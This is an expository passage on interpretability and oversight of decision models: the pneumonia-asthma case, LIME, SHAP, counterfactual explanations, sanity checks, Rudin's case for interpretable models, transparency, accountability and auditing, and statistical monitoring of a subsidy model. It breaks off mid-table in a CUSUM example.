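The history of the pneumonia model begins in the mid-1990s, when an American project set out to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks predicted best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived.

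Another team member was training a less accurate method that produced readable rules, and one rule was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The doctors told the researchers that the pattern was probably real. Hospitals considered asthma so dangerous that they often sent pneumonia patients who had it straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than those without asthma.

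The researchers assumed that the neural network contained the same pattern. They could have repaired it, for instance by retraining without asthma patients, but they rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else needed repair. Perhaps pregnant women also received aggressive care and so looked safe in the data. They chose logistic regression instead, which had also picked up the asthma pattern, but in a single weight that anyone could change.

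Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained their additive model on 9,847 of the project's patients. It had an AUC of 0.857 on another 4,352 patients held back for testing, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees, 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the 1990s project had missed, and the researchers suspect these two patterns have the same cause as the asthma one.

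High accuracy had not exposed the problem because the test patients came from the same hospitals and had received the same care as the training patients. Among them, people with asthma died less often, so a model that rated them as low risk was correct. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) explains that learning this pattern improves the model's score on the test set. Patients would have been harmed only if a hospital had acted on the prediction and sent them home, withdrawing the care that had kept them alive. Accuracy on past records measures how well a model predicts outcomes under past decisions, not what will happen if its predictions change those decisions.

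The pattern is an error only for some purposes. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, points out that an insurer setting money aside for future patients would want the pattern in the model. Caruana also argues against deleting asthma from the data, and prefers to keep the feature visible and edit its curve. A hospital could set the curve to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. The data contain too few asthma patients who went without prompt treatment to estimate by how much, so the new curve would depend on medical judgement.

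The case is good evidence that reading a model can reveal a fault nobody had thought to test for. But recognising the fault required doctors who knew how their hospitals treated asthma, and a reader without that knowledge might have overlooked the less surprising curve for chest pain. Caruana and colleagues tested the model on past records, not on patients whose admission depended on it.

### Three ways to explain a model from outside

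Many organisations use models that nobody can read in this way. LIME, Shapley values and counterfactual explanations can all work by running the model on altered inputs and comparing the outputs.

#### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a simple model around a single case. For a model that sorts messages by topic, it works as follows:

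1. Describe the message in terms a person understands, such as a list of its words, even if the model uses more complicated features.
2. Create thousands of variants by deleting words at random.
3. Run the model on each variant and record the output.
4. Give each variant a weight according to how close it is to the original message.
5. Fit a linear model with only a few words to the weighted outputs. The coefficients of those words are the explanation.

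The fit minimises the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² over all variants z, where f is the original model, g is the simple one, and π is the closeness weight.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a model that separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanation for one message listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. As in the asthma example, the held-out data had the same pattern, so measuring accuracy on it did not reveal the problem.

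The simple model can fit poorly if the original model behaves irregularly even near the case. Some behaviour also cannot be expressed in the chosen terms. For example, if a model labels a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tint, a list of image regions will not convey that. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that the random sampling makes the explanation itself uncertain. Two runs on the same file could therefore give an applicant different reasons.

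#### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) adapted them into a method called SHAP. It takes the gap between one person's score and the average score and divides it among that person's features.

Suppose that a credit model produces risk scores from 0 to 100, where higher is worse, and that the average score is 20. Given only one applicant's income, the expected score is 30. Given only her debt, it is 40. Given both, it is 70, which is her actual score. How much each feature adds depends on which comes first:

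| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 30 − 20 = 10 | 70 − 30 = 40 |
| Debt, then income | 70 − 40 = 30 | 40 − 20 = 20 |
| Average | 20 | 30 |

SHAP credits income with 20 points and debt with 30, which together make up the 50 points between the average and her score. For M features, the credit for feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

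The sum runs over every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the expected score given only those features. The factorials give equal weight to every order in which the features can be added.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that give each feature one number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the credits add up to the model's output, a missing feature gets no credit, and a feature's credit never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Exact calculation is rarely practical because it covers every set of features, and 20 features form more than a million sets. Software therefore approximates the values and often treats features as independent. It may then run the model on people who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment.

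The credits leave out much of what the applicant would want to know. Debt's credit of 30 does not mean that her score would fall by 30 if she paid off her debt. Removing all information about her debt lowers the expected score by 40, but that figure averages over other people's debts instead of using an amount she could reach. The credits also do not show how the features work together. Income alone adds 10 points and debt alone adds 20, so the remaining 20 arise only from the combination, and SHAP splits them equally between the two. The credits also do not show how far she is from the lender's threshold, whether the score is accurate, or whether the lender may lawfully use these features.

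#### Counterfactual explanations

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes telling people what would have changed the result. In the paper's example, a lender refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 and says that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan.

To produce such a statement, the lender first specifies the output it wants, such as a score that passes the threshold. It then decides which features may change, ruling out impossible changes such as a lower age, and chooses a measure of distance between records. A program searches for the record closest to the applicant's that produces that output, and the lender reports the differences.

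Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual explanation by running the altered record through it. The explanation is faithful in that narrow sense, although it reveals almost nothing about the rest of the model. It also holds every other feature fixed, so an applicant who changes jobs to earn £45,000 may have a shorter employment record and still be rejected. Counterfactual fairness, by contrast, accounts for such knock-on effects.

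The choice of distance measure also matters, because £15,000 more income may be a smaller change than £5,000 less debt for one person and a larger change for another. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend offering several counterfactuals. They want these to help people understand decisions, find grounds to challenge them, and improve their chances next time.

### Testing whether explanations are faithful

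Doshi-Velez and Kim regard experiments with real users doing real work as the strongest test of an explanation. Such experiments measure whether explanations help people, not whether they are faithful to the model. Faithfulness is hard to test directly because nobody has a correct explanation of a complex model to compare with. Researchers have instead checked for signs that an explanation does not depend on the model, built artificial data with known answers, and proved theorems.

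#### Scrambling the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter to a prediction. In one test, they replaced a trained network's parameters with random ones, layer by layer, and redrew the maps. In another, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. A map that describes what a network has learned should change considerably in both tests.

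When the researchers randomised the model's parameters, the maps from GradCAM changed, as did those based on plain gradients, which measure how much a small change in each pixel would alter the output. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM still produced nearly the same maps. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several layers had been randomised, although the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original. A person could easily have mistaken the picture for a valid explanation. An edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced similar pictures.

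*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of sanity checks depend on the task. On images with two objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the modified test. A plausible reason it failed the original test is that an ordinary photograph often has only one object to highlight, so maps from a trained and a random network look alike. Failing the original test is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first seemed. Passing shows only that the map depends on the model, which can also be true of a wrong explanation.

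#### Comparing methods on known answers

Methods that explain the same model can disagree, and agreement would not prove them right. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, therefore generated three artificial datasets from formulas that used only five or six of 20 features. The remaining features were noise. Katakam trained neural networks on the data and measured how much of the credit each explanation method gave to the noise:

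| Share of credit given to noise | Linear formula | Nonlinear formula | Formula with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG (Katakam's method) | 7% | 24% | 40% |
| SHAP | 16% | 41% | 50% |
| Integrated Gradients | 24% | 45% | 53% |
| Input × gradient | 30% | 46% | 54% |
| LIME | 17% | 62% | 63% |

A method that gave every feature equal credit would assign 75% of it to noise in the first two columns and 70% in the last. LIME did only slightly better on the harder formulas.

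The benchmark is a limited test of faithfulness because Katakam derived the correct answers from the formula behind the data, not from the trained network, which classified between 84% and 92% of test cases correctly. If a network had come to rely on noise, a faithful explanation would have scored lower for showing this.

Katakam also compared the methods on real records of incomes and credit card defaults. For each method, Katakam replaced the features it rated most important on average with their mean values, retrained the model and measured the loss of accuracy. The loss was almost the same for all five methods. An organisation could therefore find that its methods identify the features that matter overall about equally well, and still have no assurance that they give the same reasons for an individual applicant.

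#### What attributions cannot show

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a more general limit for methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the credits it assigns add up to the gap between the model's output and its average output. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the credit it would get if its function were the whole model.

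A case with a single feature shows the problem with these properties. Suppose two credit models use only debt, and both give an applicant a score of 70 and have an average score of 40. Completeness then requires the explanation to attribute 30 points to debt in both models. But near the applicant's level of debt, more debt may raise the score in one model and lower it in the other, as long as the models also differ elsewhere in a way that keeps their averages equal. The applicant sees "debt: +30" either way and cannot tell whether paying off some of the debt would help. Linearity extends the problem to models that add up several features.

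Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for model classes as flexible as ordinary neural networks, no rule for reading such credits is guaranteed to beat random guessing about whether a feature raises or lowers the output for similar inputs, or whether it affects the output there at all. This is a worst-case result, so the credits may still be informative for many actual models, and they are reliable for linear models. But they also report failures on average, both in theory for polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. For example, a lender who wants to know whether less debt would lower the score can reduce the debt in the record and run the model again.

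*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related result for much simpler functions. Crediting each feature separately can fail even when there is only one group of correlated features. The paper also proves that crediting whole groups of features can succeed, which suggests that an explanation should sometimes credit "income and job together" instead of dividing the credit between them.

### Rudin's argument for using only interpretable models

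Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that where decisions seriously affect people's lives, organisations should use interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. Rudin also counts secret models as black boxes, even simple ones.

Rudin calls the general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, though many researchers assume it exists and Lundberg and Lee cite it as a reason for developing SHAP. When the data are carefully prepared and consist of meaningful features, such as age, income or past offences, simple methods usually predict about as well as complex ones. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while reading the models let the team correct the data and improve the predictions significantly. Caruana and colleagues'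 additive model also matched boosted trees on hospital readmissions, with an AUC of 0.783 for each.

Rudin's best-known example is a set of rules for the Florida defendants in the COMPAS dispute, produced by a program called CORELS:

- If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
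- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS searches for the list that minimises the share of wrong predictions plus λ times the number of rules. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point. The resulting list had similar error rates to COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

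This comparison is stronger evidence against secrecy than against complexity. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin notes that it would apparently be interpretable if its owner published it. Rudin also cites better evidence on complexity, from research in which standard and interpretable machine learning methods predicted re-offending about equally well. Readers can also see from the rules that the model treats young men differently from young women, but they still have to decide whether it should.

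Rudin next argues that an explanation simpler than the model cannot be completely faithful to it. If the explanation matched the model everywhere, it would be the model, and the organisation could discard the original. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the person reading it doesn't know which cases those are. Even when its predictions match the model's, it may reach them in a different way. For example, ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to the COMPAS scores, and Rudin objects that COMPAS itself may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history. This objection does not affect ProPublica's error rates, which required no explanation of the model.

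Even a correct explanation may leave out too much. Rudin shows two saliency maps for the same photograph, one explaining why it might show a Siberian husky and the other why it might show a flute. The maps look nearly identical because they show which parts of the image the network uses, but not how it uses them.

The argument also rests on two practical premises. The first is that people who make decisions often have to combine a score with facts outside the data, which is difficult if they don't know what the score covers. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges are unaware of this. The second is that complicated models make clerical mistakes more likely. If staff mistype 1% of the entries on a 130-entry form, more than half of all forms will contain an error.

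Rudin concludes by suggesting a rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, would forbid the use of a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, so they would at least have to try those methods. Rudin accepts that interpretable models take more expertise and computing effort to build, but argues that this costs less than using a flawed model. A larger obstacle is that a company cannot easily charge for each use of a model that consists of three published rules.

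### Images, text and narrower questions

The accuracy premise is strongest for tables of meaningful features, and one reply is that much important data comes in other forms. A single pixel in an X-ray means nothing, so an additive model with one curve per pixel would not be interpretable. Lipton notes that simple models often come close to the accuracy of complex ones only if developers first convert raw data into elaborate features, and that the simple models are then no longer decomposable because nobody can understand their inputs. Large language models, which now handle much of the work with text, have far too many parameters for anyone to simulate them.

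Rudin replies that developers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, for example by having them compare a new image with known cases. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image classifier called HiT that shows how much each patch of an image contributes to the result. Its maps changed substantially when the researchers randomised its layers, so they depend on what the model has learned. But Rudin's own objection about the husky and the flute applies to these maps too, since they do not show what the model found in a patch. Rudin defines interpretability differently for each domain. A broader definition makes it easier to claim that an interpretable alternative exists, but it gives less assurance that a person could follow that model's reasoning.

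Lipton raises a different concern, that insisting on transparent models to win doctors' trust could hold back more accurate models that would improve care. Rudin's proposed rule avoids this conflict because it applies only where accuracy is equal, so it leaves open what a hospital should do if the black box is clearly more accurate.

Other critics question how faithful an explanation needs to be. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, compare LIME and similar methods to scientific models. Engineers still use Newtonian physics, which is false at very small and very large scales, because they know where it fails. Similarly, an approximation that is wrong in 10% of cases can be useful to someone who knows which cases those are. Mittelstadt and colleagues add that researchers seldom test or document these limits, and that an approximation can mislead people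 who do not understand its limits. Their defence of approximations therefore applies much better to explanations for trained analysts than to explanations for loan applicants.

Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020) argue in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* that the required explanation should depend on who needs it and what harm could follow. If a partly self-driving car fails to detect a cyclist, the driver needs to know only that, and immediately. Engineers investigating a crash need a detailed record of how the car reached its decisions.

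A limited explanation is most useful for finding faults. Explaining one message with LIME was enough to show that a model relied on headers. Rudin concedes that even an added explanation would have exposed the problem with a network that read the word "portable" on X-rays, which indicates the type of machine used and not disease. A developer can test such a suspicion by removing the word and running the model again, so if the explanation was unfaithful, the developer has only wasted a check. An explanation that reveals no fault gives much less reassurance, because the method may have missed one. An applicant who receives a single explanation of a refusal usually has no access to the model and cannot run that check, so Rudin's objection about the unreliable tenth of explanations matters most in lending, bail and similar decisions. In these areas, the data also usually consist of meaningful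 features, and an interpretable model is most likely to be available.

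## What transparency means and what disclosure can show

An applicant can check an explanation only if the lender also discloses information about the model. Transparency means disclosing this information, and it is independent of how readable the model is. Suppose a lender scores applicants with thousands of decision trees built on 500 features and publishes all the code. Anyone can download and run the model, but nobody can follow how it reaches a score. The Finnish credit score was a readable table of points, but the applicant could not see it. Requiring the lender to publish the table would have solved his problem. Publication would help the first lender's applicants only if someone with the right skills tested the model for them.

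### Three sources of opacity

In 2016 Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why people cannot see how an algorithm works: secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity. *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) pairs each with a remedy. Most people cannot read code, so better education would help, as would independent experts who advise those affected. Some models are too complex even for experts, and the main remedy is to use more interpretable ones. Secrecy is harder to remove, because companies and governments benefit from it. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) adds that explanation tools can help with lack of expertise and with complexity, but not when an organisation wants to conceal something.

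*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) is more optimistic about secrecy, treating it as a policy choice that ordinary legal reform can undo by requiring disclosure or giving auditors access. It treats complexity as harder to fix, since a regulator can receive every document and still lack the staff to review them. The two positions are compatible if the reforms needed to end secrecy are legally simple but politically difficult to pass.

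Organisations usually defend secrecy by saying that applicants would game the system or that competitors would copy it. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that regulators should not take either defence at face value, because the organisation may be hiding bias or careless design. They count a change in behaviour as gaming only if it wins the applicant an undeserved approval. An applicant who learns that debt matters and pays some off has become a better borrower. Where the risks are real, they recommend disclosing different things to different audiences instead of keeping everything secret.

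### What to disclose, and to whom

"Disclosure" covers many kinds of information, and few are useful to everyone:

| Object of disclosure | Who can use it | What for |
|---|---|---|
| Existence of the system | Applicants, the public | Knowing that there is something to ask about |
| Purpose | The public, regulators | Judging whether the organisation should predict this at all |
| Data | Applicants, regulators | Correcting a wrong entry, finding an unlawful criterion |
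| Code | Regulators and other specialists | Running the model on test cases |
| Performance | Staff who use the scores | Deciding how far to rely on a score |
| Errors by group | Regulators, the public | Seeing who bears the mistakes |
| Appeals procedure | Applicants | Challenging a decision |

A model card is a short document that a developer publishes with a model. It typically states the intended uses, describes the data, and reports test results, often broken down by group. A card for a lending model might warn against using the model for mortgages and give false positive rates for men and women. That would help a bank decide whether to buy the model, but a rejected applicant would learn little from it, because the developer doesn't know what threshold the bank chose or how to appeal the bank's decision.

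A public algorithm register lists the systems a government uses, usually with their purposes and the offices responsible. It mainly lets the public know that these systems exist. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), which examines Canada's system for sorting visa applications, observes that registers and impact assessments often favour complete, consistent and machine-readable entries over the context a reader would need. People who must interpret a decision without access to its logic tend to develop "folk theories", informal explanations based on their own experience, which even a fully accurate register entry may not correct.

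### Seeing a system and holding someone accountable

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford made the best-known case against relying on disclosure. According to *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025), they object that the ideal of transparency confuses seeing a system with understanding it, and assumes that the system won't change while people examine it. If a lender retrains its model every month, for example, a published version is out of date within a month. Ananny and Crawford also argue that visibility can harm the people it exposes and can create false confidence in systems too complex to understand.

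Even a reader who understands a system may have no power over it. *Designing Accountable Systems* (Kacianka, 2021) sets out a widely used definition of accountability by the political scientist Mark Bovens, in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, and the forum can ask questions, pass judgement and bring about consequences. Publishing a document meets at most the first part. For example, when the AI company Anthropic revised its published safety policy, outside observers described several commitments as weaker, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that no external body could object, demand a justification or impose consequences.

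*AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023) warns that disclosure can also burden users who lack the training to interpret it, and that organisations can use it to bury information. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), a project that scores AI companies on what they disclose, acknowledges that companies often keep bad practices unless the public or a government presses them to change.

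Disclosure still serves a purpose, since a forum cannot question conduct it knows nothing about. *SoK* (2023), a survey of log-based transparency tools, cites Amitai Etzioni, who sees little evidence that transparency is an effective means of accountability. But it also reports that in countries without effective accountability rules, transparency can let people bypass corrupt official audits.

### Kroll on fitness for purpose

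Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, rejects some critics' conclusion that complex systems are beyond examination. Whoever puts a system into use has decided that it is good enough for some purpose, and others can ask for the grounds for that decision even if nobody can trace the model's calculations. In Kroll's view, an organisation that had no grounds has committed malpractice and should not be able to blame the technology.

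Kroll describes two ways to examine a system. One is to look at its design, asking who set the requirements, which alternatives they rejected, and how they know the system meets the requirements in practice. The other is to look at its inputs, outputs and outcomes. ProPublica used the second method to find the gap in COMPAS error rates, without seeing how the score worked.

An explanation of one decision can fail to reveal a flaw that such an examination would reveal. In Kroll's example, a credit model learns that well-dressed borrowers have higher incomes. An applicant given a faithful explanation would learn that their clothes lowered their score. Someone assessing the model's fitness would reject it, because wearing nice clothes does not make anyone creditworthy.

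The argument shows that someone with access can examine a system. Kroll concedes that the people who need design records for a review generally cannot get them, and that authorities sometimes fail to act on evidence they already have. Kroll and the critics of transparency both trace these problems more to power than to technology. The result of an examination also depends on the examiner's purpose, as it did with the pneumonia models.

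### Proving that one rule applied to everyone

Kroll also argues that publishing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a system. Cryptography provides the clearest case of oversight without publication, and the encrypted paper trails that Felten and Kroll proposed at the 2014 workshop used it. *accountable algorithms* (2016), a blog post on later work in this line, calls the goal procedural regularity, meaning that an organisation fixes a rule in advance and applies it consistently in all cases. A lender could demonstrate this as follows:

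1. Before it takes any applications, the lender combines its scoring rule f with a long random number r and puts both through a one-way function H. The result is a short string, c = H(f, r), which the lender publishes. This string is the commitment.
2. Nobody can work back from c to the rule. The lender, for its part, cannot feasibly find a different rule that produces the same string, so it can no longer change the rule unnoticed.
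3. With each decision y on an applicant's file x, the lender issues a zero-knowledge proof. This is a mathematical demonstration that the lender knows an f and an r for which c = H(f, r) and f(x) = y, and it reveals neither of them.
4. The applicant checks the proof against the published string, using public software.

*Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning*, a talk abstract on such a protocol, describes the resulting records as audit logs whose integrity anyone can verify. The records would also help a regulator that later demands to see the rule. The lender would have to hand over f and r, and the regulator could recompute the string to check that the lender had not altered the rule.

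The proof establishes consistency, but not whether the rule is good. A rule that deducts points for speaking Finnish would pass every check, as would one that included an exception for the owner's relatives from the start. The proof also does not show that the facts in the file are correct, or that staff acted on the computed decision. The blog post treats checking for discrimination and compliance with the law as further investigations, which procedural regularity makes easier.

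### Overseeing a complex model through a summary

A regulator that wants to influence the rule itself needs to know something about its content. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, model a regulator that cannot take in all of a lender's prediction model, because the model is too complex or the lender wants to protect it. The lender wants the most accurate predictions of repayment, while the regulator also wants, for example, scores that remain reliable in a recession or a smaller gap between groups.

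The regulator can limit the lender to a simple formula on a few variables, which the regulator can read and control completely. Or it can allow any model and check a summary, the coefficients from a linear regression of the model's scores on a few chosen variables. The regulator sets the required values of these coefficients. Blattner and colleagues prove that the lender will then comply on everything the summary covers and follow its own preference on everything else.

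In a made-up example based on one of theirs, half of all applicants have a past default, which lowers the predicted chance of repayment by 30 percentage points. The lender and the regulator agree on this. Independently of that, 30% of applicants have a credit line secured on their home, for which the lender's model adds 10 points. The regulator wants to deduct 10 points instead, because these borrowers may be riskier in a recession. The regulator's loss is the average squared difference between the actual score and the one it wants. If the lender and the regulator disagree by d points about the credit line, this loss is d² × 0.3 × 0.7.

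| Policy | Regulator wants −10 | Regulator wants +8 |
|---|---|---|
| Allow only a formula based on past defaults | 21 | 13 |
| Allow any model, check its use of past defaults | 84 | 1 |
| Allow any model, check its use of credit lines | 0 | 0 |

When the disagreement is large and the summary misses it, the regulator does better with the ban, because ignoring credit lines is better than rewarding them. When the disagreement is small, the ban discards useful information to prevent a minor harm. Checking how the model uses credit lines is best in both cases. But a summary designed to describe the model's average behaviour would cover past defaults instead, because they account for much more of the variation in scores.

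The general condition has the same form. Let L be the lender's preferred score and R the regulator's. If the regulator checks a summary, its loss is what remains of L − R after the best fit on the summary variables. If it bans complex models, its loss is what remains of R after the best simple formula. Allowing complex models is better for the regulator exactly when

min E[(L − R − s)²] < min E[(R − t)²],

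where s ranges over linear combinations of the summary variables and t over the permitted simple formulas. A ban therefore costs more than it gains whenever the disagreement is easier to summarise than the ideal score itself. The left side is smallest when the regulator chooses summary variables that track the disagreement, which is why a disclosure aimed at the suspected harm beats a general one.

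Blattner and colleagues tested this on about 300,000 American credit files of people who opened a credit card in 2012. Their complex model used boosted trees and 518 variables to predict default within two years, and their simple one was a linear regression on five variables. Neither used race or ethnicity, which the team inferred from names and addresses to measure disparities. The researchers approved every applicant with a predicted chance of repayment of at least 85%, and measured results on files held back from training.

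| Model | Approval gap, majority minus minority (percentage points) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, unregulated | 4.55 | 0.0934 |
| Simple, lender's choice | 1.79 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, regulator's choice | 1.00 | 0.1142 |
| Complex, general summary | 0.87 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted summary | 0.04 | 0.1031 |

The targeted summary nearly eliminated the approval gap, and the model still predicted better than either simple model. The general summary included the number of accounts that had been 60 or more days overdue, while the targeted one included average credit card limits, which are better indicators of group membership. In a second test, where the regulator cared about losses in a recession, the two summaries performed almost equally well because the variables they covered were more alike than in the first test.

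These results count against a five-variable limit more than against interpretable models in general. A linear regression on all 518 variables had an error of 0.0959, close to that of the boosted trees. In Lipton's terms, such a formula is too long to simulate but still decomposable. Blattner and colleagues did not test the additive models Caruana favours or the short rule lists Rudin favours. The advantage also depends on whether the gap is measured in approvals or average scores. The gap in average scores was 4.0 points with the targeted summary and 3.5 with the regulator's simple model.

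Their regulator also knows the patterns in the data and suspects a particular harm, so it can choose a summary to match. A targeted summary would not have revealed the asthma rule to a hospital regulator who had never thought to ask about asthma.

### Reasons to stay opaque

So far the lender's model has been as readable as it happens to be. In practice firms choose how much to invest in explainability, and disclosure rules affect that choice. Lambin and Raizonville (2022), in *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits*, model a firm whose algorithm may break the rules without the firm's knowledge. Making the algorithm more explainable costs money but helps the firm find and fix violations. The firm's expected fine is

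(1 − p) × m × η × F,

where p is the probability that the algorithm complies, m the probability of an audit, η the probability that an audit detects a violation, and F the fine.

If explainability does not affect η, the threat of audits always leads firms to invest in explainability. Requiring firms to disclose how explainable their algorithms are then strengthens this effect, because an explainable algorithm signals compliance and the regulator audits it less often.

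The result can reverse if explainability also helps the auditor. Take a made-up firm with a 90% chance of compliance, a 50% chance of an audit and a possible fine of €10 million. If auditors detect 30% of violations in an opaque algorithm and 80% in an explainable one, explainability raises the expected fine from €150,000 to €400,000. The firm will keep its algorithm opaque unless better compliance and cheaper internal checks offset the extra €250,000. Mandatory disclosure can strengthen this incentive, since a regulator that knows which algorithms are explainable may concentrate its audits where it expects to find violations. If that raises the chance of an audit to 75%, the expected fine for an explainable algorithm rises to €600,000.

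Lambin and Raizonville conclude that in such cases a regulator should consider setting a minimum standard of explainability, or not auditing at all. Their argument is theoretical. How often it applies depends on how much explainability helps auditors, which they do not measure.

Cofone and Strandburg propose starting with error rates, which avoids part of this problem because a firm can disclose them without revealing its formula or helping anyone game it. If error rates differed widely between groups, or if one type of error were much more common than the other, the firm would be presumed to owe further disclosure unless it could show otherwise. A firm could not avoid this first step by keeping its model opaque, because errors can be counted without explaining the model. Counting them does require knowing the true outcomes, however, and a lender does not know whether the people it refused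 would have repaid.

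## What it means to monitor decisions and assure their outcomes

Before an organisation can count its errors, it has to find out what was true in each case, which often takes longer and costs more than running the model. Suppose a city agency that pays rent subsidies uses a model to flag applicants who are probably ineligible, and caseworkers usually refuse the people it flags.

Testing before release means running the model on past applications, made under past rules, and counting its mistakes. It usually leaves out what caseworkers do with a flag. Monitoring begins once the agency uses the model. Every month, the agency checks who applied, whom it refused and who was in fact eligible. For an audit, outside experts might spend six weeks checking the system against equality law. The agency's assurance claim would draw on all this evidence and cover only these subsidies in this city.

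In *System Cards for AI-Based Automated Decision Systems*, Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022) list 56 audit criteria covering the data, the model, the code and the wider system. They still consider real-time monitoring of fairness necessary, because some discrimination may become apparent only after release.

### Setting up a monitoring scheme

The agency could proceed as follows:

1. State the acceptable outcome. The agency decides that the worst error is refusing an eligible applicant, so it tracks the false positive rate. It accepts a rate of 10% and wants to know if the rate for applicants born abroad reaches 15%.
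2. Log every decision. Each entry contains the applicant's data, the version of the model, the score, the threshold and what the caseworker decided. Without the last item, the agency would be monitoring the model and not the decisions.
3. Obtain the truth later. Investigators fully check a random 5% of all applications, flagged or not, without seeing what the model predicted.
4. Compare the groups. Among the eligible applicants in this sample, the agency calculates what share the model flagged and what share caseworkers refused, separately for people born abroad and people born in the country.
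5. Set the alarm level before any results arrive, so that nobody can adjust it to avoid an embarrassing finding.
6. Name who acts. One official has the authority to change the threshold, suspend the model and reopen refusals, and a deadline for deciding.

The third step largely determines how quickly the scheme can detect a problem. Two conventional settings are 5% significance, which means that a test raises a false alarm 5% of the time when the groups' rates are equal, and 80% power, which means that it detects a real gap of the chosen size 80% of the time. To tell apart two rates p₁ and p₂, the agency then needs roughly this many people in each group:

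n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the two settings. For rates of 10% and 15%, n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or about 680.

All 680 people sampled in each group must be eligible applicants, because the false positive rate is calculated only for them. With a random 5% follow-up, about 13,600 eligible people in each group have to apply before the sample contains 680 of them. If 1,600 eligible people born abroad apply each month, this takes eight and a half months. If their false positive rate is actually 15% rather than 10%, about 680 more of them will have been mistakenly flagged by then.

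Smaller gaps take far longer to find. Telling 10% from 12% requires about 3,800 eligible people per group, or 77,000 if only 5% are followed up. The agency could instead investigate a quarter of the applications from people born abroad. It could then find a five-point gap in under two months, if the other group supplied enough cases in that time. But a full investigation is a burden, and people born abroad would bear five times as much of it per applicant.

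### Drift and repeated testing

A system that passed its first test can still drift. If a factory closes and many newly unemployed people apply, the agency can detect the change by comparing recent applications in its log with the training data. If a new law raises the income limit, people whom the model learned to flag become eligible, and the agency generally needs to know which recent applicants were actually eligible to detect this. In medicine, *From Algorithm to Bedside* lists changes in coding practice, laboratory equipment, patients and treatment as causes of drift, and reports that models developed before the COVID-19 pandemic performed unpredictably during it.

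Testing each month's results separately creates a problem of its own. With a 5% risk of a false alarm each month, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Statisticians therefore use sequential tests, which allow for repeated looks at the data. One of them, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), adds up deviations so that several small ones can together raise an alarm:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

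Here xₜ is this month's false positive rate in percent, and k is a value between the acceptable rate and the rate the agency wants to detect. The agency raises an alarm when S passes a limit h. With k = 12.5 and h = 7, a run of bad months might look like this:

| Month | False positive rate | S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 0 |
| 2 | 9% | 0 |
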